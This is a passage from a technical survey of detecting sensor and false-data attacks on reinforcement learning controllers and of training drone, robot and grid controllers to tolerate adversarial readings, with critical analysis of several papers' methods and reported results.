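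They trained only on attacks they considered small, expecting that a detector sensitive to these would also detect larger ones. The false data raised or lowered each meter's reading by 0.02 to 0.06, which is 1.4 to 4.2 standard deviations of the meter noise. They tested eight kinds of attack, with 10,000 runs each, and counted an attack as caught if the alarm came within ten steps. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were real, leaving out those that came too late, and *recall* is the share of attacks caught in time, leaving out runs that ended in a false alarm.

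| Cost of one step of delay | Average steps to a false alarm | Precision | Recall, six kinds of attack | Recall, structured false data | Recall, broken power lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 947,000 | 99.7–99.8% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.02 | 7.9 million | over 99.9% | 100% | 94.5% | 97.9% |

Structured false data match a different state of the grid, so they satisfy the meter equations. The detector could still catch them because the phase angles appeared to jump by about 0.1 in one step, compared with a normal change of about 0.01.

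The two baselines raise an alarm when a single set of measurements differs too much from the filter's prediction. Kurt and colleagues plot each detector's average delay against its false-alarm probability. The learned detector did clearly better in almost every case, except that all three caught blocked meters almost at once. They credit the training, which they say taught it to tell a brief burst of noise from a lasting attack.

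The reported figures cast doubt on that explanation. The 13 phase angles can't account for the noise in ten of the 23 dimensions of the meter data, and the size of this leftover noise follows a chi-squared distribution. An independent calculation from that distribution shows that a healthy reading exceeds the lowest of the detector's cut-offs about once in 1.3 million steps, and the next one about once in 11 million. These intervals are close to the reported times to a false alarm and have almost the same ratio. A rule that waited for a second high reading would have raised false alarms far less often. The trained detectors therefore probably stopped at the first reading above a fixed cut-off, and the window had little effect. Some of the advantage over the baselines may come from the signal, because the learned detector compares measurements with the filter's corrected estimate, while the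 baselines compare them with its prediction.

The precision also depends on how often attacks happen. In the tests, an attack began after about 2,560 steps on average, which left little time for a false alarm. If attacks came once in ten million steps, the detector with $c = 0.2$ would raise about ten false alarms for every real one, and its precision would drop from 99.7% to about 9%.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, Cooper and Meyn (2025) prove that a version of Q-learning converges for such stopping problems when the value estimate is a weighted sum of suitable features, and give an example in which unsuitable features make it unstable. In their simulations, the learned rules performed nearly as well as the chosen features allowed, but with poorly chosen features they could still fall well short of the best possible detector.

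### Detecting an attack from unexpected rewards

A trained policy's value network already predicts future reward. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) use errors in these predictions as the alarm. Their method, the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy, has two sub-policies, one for normal operation and one for attacks. A third network, the master policy, chooses whether to keep the current sub-policy or switch. Its only inputs are two numbers, the recent advantage estimates for the two sub-policies, so it receives no sensor readings.

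The example of the drone that is either level or tilted shows how an attack changes the prediction error. When the drone is level and the sensor is accurate, the reward is 1 and the next state is also level, so the error is $1 + 0.9\times 10 - 10 = 0$. If the drone is tilted but the sensor keeps reading "level", the reward is 0 and the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. Without an attack, an error of −1 never occurs in the level state, so the master can learn to switch when it appears.

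Harmless false readings do not trigger this signal, an advantage over a residual test. But it arrives only after the drone has acted on a harmful reading and lost reward, as Havens and colleagues acknowledge, so it comes too late to prevent a collision.

A bigger obstacle is the method's assumption that the adversary can't affect the reward. A simulator calculates the reward from the true state, but a real drone would have to calculate it from its own sensors, so the same false reading would corrupt both the input and the reward used to check it. The method therefore needs a trustworthy measure of success, which amounts to a protected sensor.

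Havens and colleagues trained the sub-policies and the master with PPO's clipped objective, although their theoretical analysis extends TRPO's lower bound. Their main table of results is for an *oracle* master that is told when an attack is on, so it measures the benefit of having two policies, not the master's ability to detect attacks. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, with errors drawn at random from a fixed range. They also tested the same policies without attacks during the training period. When attack-free periods and attacks in training each lasted 200 steps on average, a single PPO policy averaged 47% of its normal return in these tests, compared with 99% for two policies and the oracle. In the training runs themselves, which included attacks, the figures were 24% and 55%. A single policy does worse because it has to average over two conflicting tasks. When the attack switched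 on and off almost every other step, the training figures were nearly equal, at 75% and 76%.

The learned master started with two untrained sub-policies and faced attacks of 5,000 steps, separated by 10,000 steps without an attack. After some training, it used one sub-policy during attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions. The paper gives no detection rate or average delay for the learned master.

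In a second test, on a grid of 11 by 11 squares, the attack reported the agent's column as its mirror image. Once the attacks began, the method needed about 50,000 actions to learn when to switch and how to move under attack, and the reward varied widely between runs. The mirrored column still gives the agent's exact position, so a policy can fully compensate for the attack. An attack that destroys information would limit what the second policy could learn. At 50 actions a second, a drone would need about 17 minutes of experience, including long attacks, before the defence worked, so this training belongs in a simulator.

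### Switching policies without declaring an attack

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, extend switching to several policies for a simulated drone that must avoid moving obstacles. They train one ordinary policy and four hardened ones with DDPG, an algorithm in which one network learns to choose actions and another, the *critic*, learns to estimate their value. While the hardened policies are being trained, an adversary controls 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each action.

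A method called *discounted Thompson sampling* chooses among the five policies. For each policy, it keeps a probability distribution over how often that policy succeeds. It draws one number from each distribution and picks the policy with the highest draw, so it still tries policies whose success rate is uncertain. It multiplies the weight of older results by 0.8 at each update, because the best choice changes with the strength of the attack. In Panda and Guo's simulations, the policy trained at 20% was the best match at one attack strength, and the policy trained at 30% was the best match at most others.

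This approach raises no alarm, so it needs no threshold. Panda and Guo measure its success by how little an attack shifts the critic's value estimates from their normal distribution. They calculate the shift by generating attacks on known, clean observations. In flight, the drone has only the attacked readings, so it can't make the same comparison directly.

The method was tested over 100 episodes with four moving obstacles and an attacker that knew the policy network. The average reward was about 50% higher than for the robust baselines, but safety improved much less, with about 5% more conflict-free flights than ordinary adversarial training and 10% more than another robust method. The number of conflicts also varied less with adversarial training. In a separate spoofing test, the position error was only 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step, on a route of about 13 units.

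Panda and Guo also claim to prove that the system is "antifragile", meaning that its expected reward keeps improving under unfamiliar attacks. In the proof, they differentiate both sides of an inequality, which is not valid because one quantity can stay above another while falling faster. Their conclusion that the reward keeps rising at a positive rate forever is also impossible if the reward has an upper limit. The theorem therefore doesn't support switching, though the simulations may.

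### Watching a trained policy from outside

An external detector monitors the policy's inputs, its internal signals or the vehicle's motion for unusual behaviour. It does not change the policy, so it can be added to a finished controller without retraining.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, monitored the 512 internal activations of a PPO network that drives a simulated car on a motorway. The attacks changed the reported positions and speeds of nearby vehicles just enough to force the car to brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. The researchers trained 11 standard anomaly detectors on only 500 normal samples. They scored each detector by its *area under the curve*, the probability that it rates a random attacked step as more anomalous than a random normal one. At the largest attack strength, this score rounded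 to 1.00 for eight of the 11 detectors and was about 0.90 for the weakest.

Pintor and colleagues measured crashes using one of the best detectors, set to flag 10% of normal steps, and assumed that the car stopped safely at the first alarm. Crash rates under attack fell sharply, but a detector that stopped every car at once would also prevent nearly every crash. An episode can last 40 steps, so if false alarms at successive steps were independent, 98.5% of full-length drives without any attack would also end in an emergency stop. The true share is probably lower because consecutive steps resemble one another, but the paper doesn't report it. The high area under the curve suggests that a much stricter threshold might work, but a driver would need to see results at that threshold.

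In a second paper, *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) monitored the output of a drone's critic over time. At each step, their detector calculates how well the new value fits the values since the last change, for every possible time of that change. It raises an alarm when the most probable time is very recent. Unlike the master policy of Havens and colleagues, this detector needs no reward in flight.

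Over 20 simulated test episodes, the detector's accuracy was close to perfect. An older change-detection test and a check on the satellite signal missed many attacks, and a neural network trained on normal sequences raised more false alarms. But the signal check was unlikely to work, because the simulated attacker copied the strength, timing and direction of the real signal. The attack was also easier to notice than its name implies. The reported position slid to a fixed point over 50 steps, then stayed there however the drone moved. Comparing it with the drone's motion sensors should expose this, but Panda and Guo didn't include that comparison. Their detector can also miss attacks, because its critic receives only the reported position. If the attacker moves that position to a place with a similar value, the detector's signal hardly changes.

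A study at East Texas A&M University used data from real flights but no reinforcement learning. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), a report from the university's communications office, describes a public dataset of 96 flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. The researchers set aside 22 whole flights for testing, so no model could score well by recognising a flight from its training data. They ignored everything the GPS receiver reported and looked for odd patterns in the drone's speed and direction. The best of the eight models were those already trained on large collections of other time series. One of these, Chronos, used ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

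This is better evidence than a simulation, and reinforcement learning has yet to match the result on real flights. However, the 97.5% score is for classifying short sequences. If precision and recall were both 97.5%, and normal and abnormal sequences were equally common, the model would flag 2.5% of normal sequences, or one every 40 seconds on average if it checked once a second. The researchers used recorded flights and have yet to run the checks in the air.

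Small samples make false-alarm rates hard to establish. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor of a drone's position residuals raised an alarm in one of ten attack-free runs, against a target of 5%. That result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attack-free flights with no alarms. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) also finds that validation in real flight is difficult, and that data representing the variety of spoofing attacks are scarce.

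### Attackers who adapt to the detector

None of these detectors was tested against an attacker trained to evade it. Pintor and colleagues' attacker, for example, was designed only to force a particular action, regardless of how the network's activations looked.

Kurt and colleagues reply to this objection that an attacker must keep the errors even smaller to escape a detector trained on small attacks, and that such errors do little damage. The argument is sound if small residuals mean small errors in the estimated state. They don't always, because the residual measures a reading's distance from a prediction that earlier false readings may already have shifted.

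Suppose the altimeter's error grows by 0.1 metres with every reading, and the filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards each one. The estimate follows the false readings, so the average residual settles at only 0.4 metres. After 100 readings, or two seconds, the estimate is almost 10 metres wrong. The CUSUM test designed for a shift of 2 metres would take about half an hour on average to raise an alarm, because a residual of 0.4 metres still lowers the total by 0.3 on average. A test designed for smaller shifts would react sooner but would need more readings to catch larger ones. None of Kurt and colleagues' eight attacks started near zero and grew slowly.

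The damage a small error does also depends on the machine. Errors equivalent to less than one degree of tilt toppled Gupta and Yang's pole, so limiting an attacker to small errors helps only if the controller can tolerate them.

A more direct approach is to train the detector against an adaptive attacker. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) does this for navigation apps, where false reports of congestion can send drivers on long detours. The attacker alters the reported travel times to lengthen journeys. The detector monitors those times and receives a fixed penalty for each false alarm.

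The algorithm keeps one list of policies for the attacker and one for the detector. In each round, it computes the equilibrium mixture of the policies on the two lists, uses deep reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, and adds each new policy to its side's list. Each new detector therefore trains against a mixture of attackers, whereas Gupta and Yang's observer trained only against the latest one. Eghtesad and colleagues report that the resulting policies are close to an equilibrium and do significantly better than the baselines on both sides.

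The model sets no perturbation budget, because a larger attack is more likely to be caught and an attacker should therefore limit itself. But it also assumes that an alarm ends the attack immediately and permanently. That is plausible for a navigation company, which can block a suspicious data source, but not for a drone, which can't switch off a transmitter on the ground. If the attack continues after the alarm, the attacker has less reason to limit it.

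A better detector would also face theoretical limits. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees detection with few false alarms, even if the attack starts after the detector does, but only as observation time tends to infinity and under an "information advantage" condition. Attacks that leave the distribution of the data unchanged remain undetectable.

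An attacker may want to set off the alarm. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes attacks that flood human operators with feints so that they miss the real attack. One response is to use reinforcement learning to decide which alerts deserve the operators' attention. If a vehicle has no operator, repeated feints could instead keep triggering its emergency procedure, so the harm from a false alarm depends partly on what the attacker can gain from it.

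## Training the controller itself to tolerate false readings

A false reading can get past both an observer and an alarm. Researchers therefore also train the controller itself, so that its actions do little harm when it unknowingly acts on false readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this problem its usual form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one element to the ordinary kind, a set $B(s)$ of readings that an adversary $\nu$ may substitute for the true state $s$:

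$$\hat s_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy acts on the false reading $\hat s_t$, but the next state depends on the true state. The adversary can't change the state or the reward directly, so all the harm comes from badly chosen actions.

In most experiments, the adversary can shift every component of the reading by up to a budget $\epsilon$, measured after the components are put on a similar scale. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the usual budget is 0.05, or roughly 5% of each component's normal variation. These shifts are much smaller than the two standard deviations allowed to Gupta and Yang's adversary, but they can affect all 17 components at once instead of only one. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces the single budget with a separate one for each component.

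### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that the state-adversarial kind may not have one, at least among policies that use only the present reading. The drone that is either level or tilted shows why. Suppose that correcting a level drone tilts it, and that the adversary can report either state at any time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected returns are:

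| Policy | Starting level | Starting tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reading, no attack | 10 | 9 |
| Follow the reading, worst attack | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Always wait | 10 | 4.5 |
| Always correct | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Following the reading is the best policy when there is no attack, but it is disastrous under one. Under attack, a policy does best to ignore the readings, but the better fixed action depends on how the drone starts. Always waiting is better from a level start, and always correcting is slightly better from a tilted one. No policy based only on the present reading earns both 10 from a level start and 4.7 from a tilted one. A policy that also keeps track of time can correct once and then wait, which earns 9 from a tilted start but only about 5 from a level one.

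Finding the worst adversary is much easier when the controller's policy is fixed, because the policy is then part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the false reading and its reward is the negative of the controller's. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, so researchers can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train the adversary. They can then use the adversary both to test the controller and to train it.

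### Unreliable sensors, false readings and physical pushes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if the adversary never changes, the controller faces a partially observable Markov decision process, because the probability of each reading in each true state is fixed. The state-adversarial problem is harder because the controller has to cope with every sensor model the adversary's budget allows, and the most harmful one depends on the controller's policy.

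It also differs from an earlier method with a similar name. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained controllers against an adversary that applies forces to the robot, for example to the hopper's foot or to the middle of a pole on a cart. The controller and the adversary both receive the true state, and TRPO trains them in turn. Pinto and colleagues wanted to prepare controllers for differences between the simulator and the real machine, since an error in the assumed friction or mass acts like an unexpected force. When they changed the robots' mass and friction after training, these controllers kept more of their return than controllers trained with TRPO alone.

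A controller that resists pushes may still be misled by false readings, which Pinto and colleagues didn't test. Suppose a drone removes a fraction $k$ of its apparent height error at every step, and the wind can move it by up to 0.1 metres per step. The wind can then hold it no more than $0.1/k$ metres from its target. Raising $k$ from 0.1 to 1 reduces this limit from 1 metre to 0.1. But an altimeter error of 5 metres eventually displaces the drone by 5 metres at either setting, and does so sooner when $k$ is 1.

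### Penalising changes in action

A controller whose action barely changes when the reading changes slightly gives the adversary little to exploit. *SA-Reg*, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds this into training:

$$\text{maximise}\quad L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big]$$

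Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's clipped objective and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. For a policy that takes one number $x$ as input and chooses actions with mean $kx$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $\lambda k^2\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. It therefore limits $k$ itself, unlike TRPO's constraint. Shen and colleagues added a similar penalty to TRPO.

The divergence is zero at the true reading, its lowest possible value, so its slope is also zero and a search for the worst reading that follows the slope can't start from there. One solution is to add random noise to the search. Another is *convex relaxation*, which computes limits that the network's output can't exceed for any reading within the budget, though these limits can overstate the true change.

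*Radial* trains the policy on the worst action probabilities. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, combine PPO's objective with a pessimistic copy of it:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \kappa\, L_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{PPO}}(\hat\pi)$$

$\hat\pi$ gives each action with a positive advantage the lowest probability that any allowed reading could produce, and each action with a negative advantage the highest. If false readings could lower the tilted drone's probability of correcting from 0.8 to 0.6, the average advantage would fall from 0 to $0.6 \times 0.9 - 0.4 \times 3.6 = -0.9$, where +0.9 is the advantage of correcting and −3.6 that of waiting. Raising the lower limit to 0.7 would halve this drop. Unlike SA-Reg, Radial hardly penalises a change between two equally good actions.

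Both methods consider one action at a time, but some routes are dangerous even if each action changes only a little. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate this with two paths home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A small deviation is harmless on the safer path and fatal on the other. Their method, *WocaR-RL*, trains a second critic to estimate the return under the worst attack at every later step:

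$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some allowed false reading could make the policy take in the next state $s'$. The critic learns from attack-free runs, because the minimum over this set accounts for the attack. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value $\underline{Q}$.

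WocaR-RL also includes a version of the SA-Reg penalty, which it weights in each state by the difference between the best and worst action values. With the action values from the original drone example, this difference is $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$ when the drone is tilted and $10 - 8.29 = 1.71$ when it is level. Training therefore penalises a change of action about 2.6 times as heavily in the tilted state as in the level one.

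### Training against a learned adversary

The other approach is to attack the controller during training. Early attempts used simple attacks that follow a critic's gradient, and Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that these could ruin learning. When the attack affected half of the training steps, the hopper's nominal return was 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, leaving the controller nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak produces little robustness.

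*ATLA*, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, is the method in the 2021 paper. Its goal is

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))$$

PPO updates the controller and the adversary in turn, much as Gupta and Yang trained their observer.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some ATLA controllers an LSTM memory, because memory had helped in a small grid world where the adversary could report a neighbouring square as the agent's position. There, the policy that was optimal without attacks repeatedly walked into a trap under attack, even though it used a table of values, not a neural network. A policy with eight internal memory states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. In the robot experiments, however, memory without adversarial training didn't make PPO robust. The simulated four-legged Ant still had a return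 of −513 under the strongest attack.

Combining ATLA, memory and an SA-Reg penalty gave the best results. The median of 21 Ant controllers kept a return of 3,765 under the strongest of hundreds of attacks, compared with 33 for ATLA without memory or penalty and 2,511 for SA-Reg alone. These scores are out of date because later tests used more attackers, but they show that a learned adversary and a penalty can complement each other. Liang and colleagues later reported that WocaR-RL matched or beat learned-adversary methods with about half the training steps on most robots, since it doesn't train an opponent.

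Researchers still differ on how to set up such training. Pinto and colleagues warned that a controller can overfit to a fixed adversary, yet *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes its training attacks against a frozen network and adds an SA-Reg penalty. In ATLA, training the controller and its value estimates on the true state instead of the false reading made results worse. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* nevertheless computes its learning targets from the true state, while its data-collecting policy acts on the false reading.

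### A bound borrowed from trust region methods

Trust region methods rely on bounds that compare the returns of two policies. A controller under attack behaves like a second policy, which responds in state $s$ as the original would respond to the false reading. Writing this second policy as $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ for the worst adversary, Andam and colleagues apply the general comparison from Achiam and colleagues' work on constrained policy optimisation and obtain

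$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{\text{wc}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the nominal return minus the worst-case return. $\max|R|$ is the largest absolute reward, and the *total variation distance* $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a false reading lowers the drone's probability of correcting from 0.8 to 0.6, the distance is 0.2. The average is over the states the policy visits when there is no attack.

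The factor in front is the sum of two effects. Different actions earn different rewards in the states the controller would have visited anyway, which contributes $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$. They also lead to different states, which contributes $2\gamma\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the two parts are 200 and 19,800. The 2020 paper had a similar bound with a small mistake in the first part, and correcting it raises the total in this example from 19,802 to 20,000.

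If the average distance is 0.01, the bound allows a loss of $20{,}000 \times 0.01 = 200$. Every return in this example lies between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200 anyway, and the bound is uninformative. It is informative only if the distance is below 0.01. For a Gaussian policy, this means that the worst false reading moves the mean action by less than about 0.025 standard deviations. For a controller that always takes the same action in a given state, any change of action gives a distance of 1, and the nominal returns that Andam and colleagues report are for controllers of this kind.

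A loose bound can still guide training, because reducing the distance lowers the limit on the loss. Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL. Both bounds contain the SA-Reg distance, and they offer this as the reason why adding SA-Reg improves those methods. The Radial bound combines the two objectives in a new way, but the WocaR-RL bound adds nothing to the SA-Reg bound. Its first term is exactly minus the loss, so the loss is at most minus the loss plus twice the SA-Reg bound, which rearranges to the SA-Reg bound itself.

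### A penalty weight that adjusts during training

With a fixed weight $\lambda$, a researcher has to train many controllers to find a good value. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss and let training adjust the weight. They call the approach *RaC*, for "robustness as a constraint". If $C(\pi)$ is the estimated upper bound on the loss and $\eta$ the tolerated share of the current return, the weight changes after each batch by

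$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \nu_2\,\big(C(\pi) - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\big)\Big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\nu_2$ a step size. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerated loss and falls once the bound is below it. *RaC-SA* uses the SA-Reg bound and *RaC-Radial* the Radial one. A third variant, *RaC-Mono*, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

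The bound is so loose that the limit is far stricter than it appears. If the discounted return is 50, the maximum reward is 1 and the tolerance is 20%, the permitted loss is 10. The SA-Reg bound falls to 10 only when the average distance is 0.0005. RaC also estimates the distance from the KL divergence, which tightens the requirement further, so the mean action can shift by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. Hardly any controller that uses its sensors could meet this requirement, so the weight would tend to keep rising.

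To prevent a runaway penalty, Andam and colleagues rescale the gradients so that the penalty can't outweigh the reward, and they cap the penalty weight $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1, chosen by a search. If the weight reaches its cap early and stays there, the method reverts to a fixed penalty that somebody had to tune. The paper plots returns during training but not the weight, so it is hard to know how much the automatic adjustment contributed.

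### A test with 2,328 attackers

A weak attack can make a fragile controller look robust. Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each of three simulated robots, while earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The attackers came from 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, and belonged to three families:

- *Robust Sarsa* (432 attackers) learns the controller's action values and looks for the reading that leads to the worst action.
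- *SA-RL* (600) is the learned adversary from the 2021 paper.
- *PA-AD* (1,296) first learns which change of action would do most harm, then finds a reading that causes it.

Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under attack across the three families, with the standard deviation between episodes. Attack budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

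| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 ± 36 → 3,796 ± 92 | 3,555 ± 5 → 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 ± 883 → 401 ± 2,097 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 ± 143 → 4,614 ± 130 | 2,877 ± 537 → 1,054 ± 864 | 4,588 ± 710 → 3,977 ± 1,357 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 ± 97 → 4,397 ± 67 | 3,147 ± 712 → 1,151 ± 48 | 4,800 ± 161 → 4,444 ± 842 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 ± 76 → 4,802 ± 93 | 2,276 ± 857 → 1,074 ± 717 | 5,763 ± 582 → 3,866 ± 1,335 |
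| RaC-Radial | 5,903 ± 54 → 3,728 ± 1,195 | 2,617 ± 692 → 1,487 ± 314 | 5,585 ± 497 → 4,644 ± 1,333 |

The best controllers lost little on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but none did well on Hopper, where the highest return under attack was 1,487. The most striking failure was SA-Reg on Walker2d, where its return fell from 6,129 to 401. Returns varied widely between episodes, and the 401 is an average of the middle half, so some of the other episodes probably went much better.

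WocaR-RL without SA-Reg did even worse on two robots, with returns under attack of −89 on HalfCheetah and 185 on Walker2d. These results aren't a fair measure of Liang and colleagues' method, because Andam and colleagues define WocaR-RL by its worst-attack objective alone. The original also has the weighted penalty, so the version with SA-Reg is closer to it.

The way the controllers were chosen also affects the comparison. For each method, Andam and colleagues searched over training settings and picked controllers with high nominal returns. They discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the one with the best attacked return. Each reported score is therefore the best of several rather than a typical result, so RaC-Radial's lead of 200 over WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on Walker2d could come from a lucky training run.

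Choosing first by nominal return may also have favoured SA-Reg controllers with a light penalty. The search covered weights up to 0.1, while those in the 2020 paper went up to 1, though the two scales may not be comparable. SA-Reg's lowest attacked return on Walker2d varies widely between studies with the same budget. The 2020 paper reported 2,076 or 2,468, depending on how training searched for the worst reading, and the 2021 paper reported 2,908. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured 997 for the median of 17 controllers. Both the attacks and the choice of controllers changed, so the drop to 401 can't be attributed to stronger attacks alone.

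The tolerance $\eta$ didn't reliably predict the loss either. RaC-Radial with a tolerance of 20% lost 43% of its return on Hopper and 37% on HalfCheetah, while RaC-SA with a tolerance of 50% lost only 4% on HalfCheetah. The comparison is rough because the tolerance applies to the discounted return. Against Robust Sarsa attacks, tightening RaC-Radial's tolerance from 20% to 10% even reduced its return on HalfCheetah from 4,680 to 888.

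One full set of attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours, and the whole test about 33,000, not counting the search for training settings or the extra tests used to select controllers. Training a single controller took only two to three hours. Few developers could repeat this test after every change to a controller, and even with 2,328 attackers, the lowest return found is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. The test also left out ATLA and controllers with memory, so we can't tell from it which of the two routes is better.

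### What robustness costs when the readings are correct

A controller that responds less to its sensors may perform worse when they are accurate. In the 2021 tests, raising the SA-Reg weight to 1 left the hopper with a nominal return of 1,436, compared with 3,705 at the weight chosen for the main comparison. Training against the worst adversary can cost even more. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises the return under the strongest attack it can find, and with their own method, BARPO. Each cell gives the nominal return followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack:

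| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Worst-case training cut the nominal return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues argue that this is mostly a failure of optimisation. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the training score of fragile policies, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one. Training that raises the score in small steps can't get past these fragile policies, so it gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

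BARPO uses a less punishing adversary. At each state, the adversary picks the reading that changes the action probabilities most, which isn't always the reading that does the most harm. The controller learns to earn a high return on those readings, with some ordinary training mixed in. These controllers had nominal returns close to or above those of ordinary PPO, and higher returns under attack than controllers given worst-case training on all four robots. Most of the 32% to 72% loss was therefore avoidable on these tasks.

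Earlier results also suggest that robustness doesn't always require a lower nominal return. On HalfCheetah in the 2021 tests, SA-Reg had a nominal return of 3,632 and a return under attack of 3,028. ATLA with memory and the same kind of penalty did better on both, with 6,157 and 4,806. On a simulated humanoid in 2020, SA-Reg raised PPO's nominal return from 5,271 to 6,624.

Li and colleagues' theory is narrower than these results because it allows only false readings that leave the best action unchanged. Under that assumption, a policy that is best without an attack can also be best under attack. But the assumption holds at most approximately for the four robots, because their actions are continuous and the best force on a joint normally changes a little whenever the state does.

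When the budget covers states that need different actions, some loss is unavoidable. The drone that has to ignore its readings is an extreme case. If it always waits, its return from a tilted start is 4.5 even when the sensor is accurate, compared with 9 for a drone that acts on its readings. The same problem occurs with Gupta and Yang's pole near the upright position, where a small error can reverse its apparent lean. Better training can't remove this part of the loss, but a smaller budget or additional measurements can.

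The more often attacks happen, the more nominal return is worth giving up for robustness. On Walker2d, the RaC-Radial controller's return was 544 lower than the SA-Reg controller's without an attack and 4,243 higher under the worst attack found. Its average return is therefore higher if more than about 11% of episodes are under such an attack. For a real walking robot, the trade could be justified at a much lower rate, because the return in these simulations doesn't include the cost of repairs after a fall.

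## Recovering drones and rovers during a sensor attack

Hardened controllers tolerate small errors, but a false satellite signal can shift a drone's reported position by 50 metres. A vehicle can't steer by such a reading, so it has to continue without it. *Recovery* means keeping the vehicle safe and on its mission while a sensor is still giving false readings.

A fail-safe, the emergency routine that lands a drone or stops a car, abandons the mission and may not be safe. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, warn that the drone may land in a dangerous place or be captured by the attacker. Capturing the drone is sometimes the attacker's goal. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, cite Iran's claim that it used a cyberattack to make an American RQ-170 surveillance drone land on Iranian territory.

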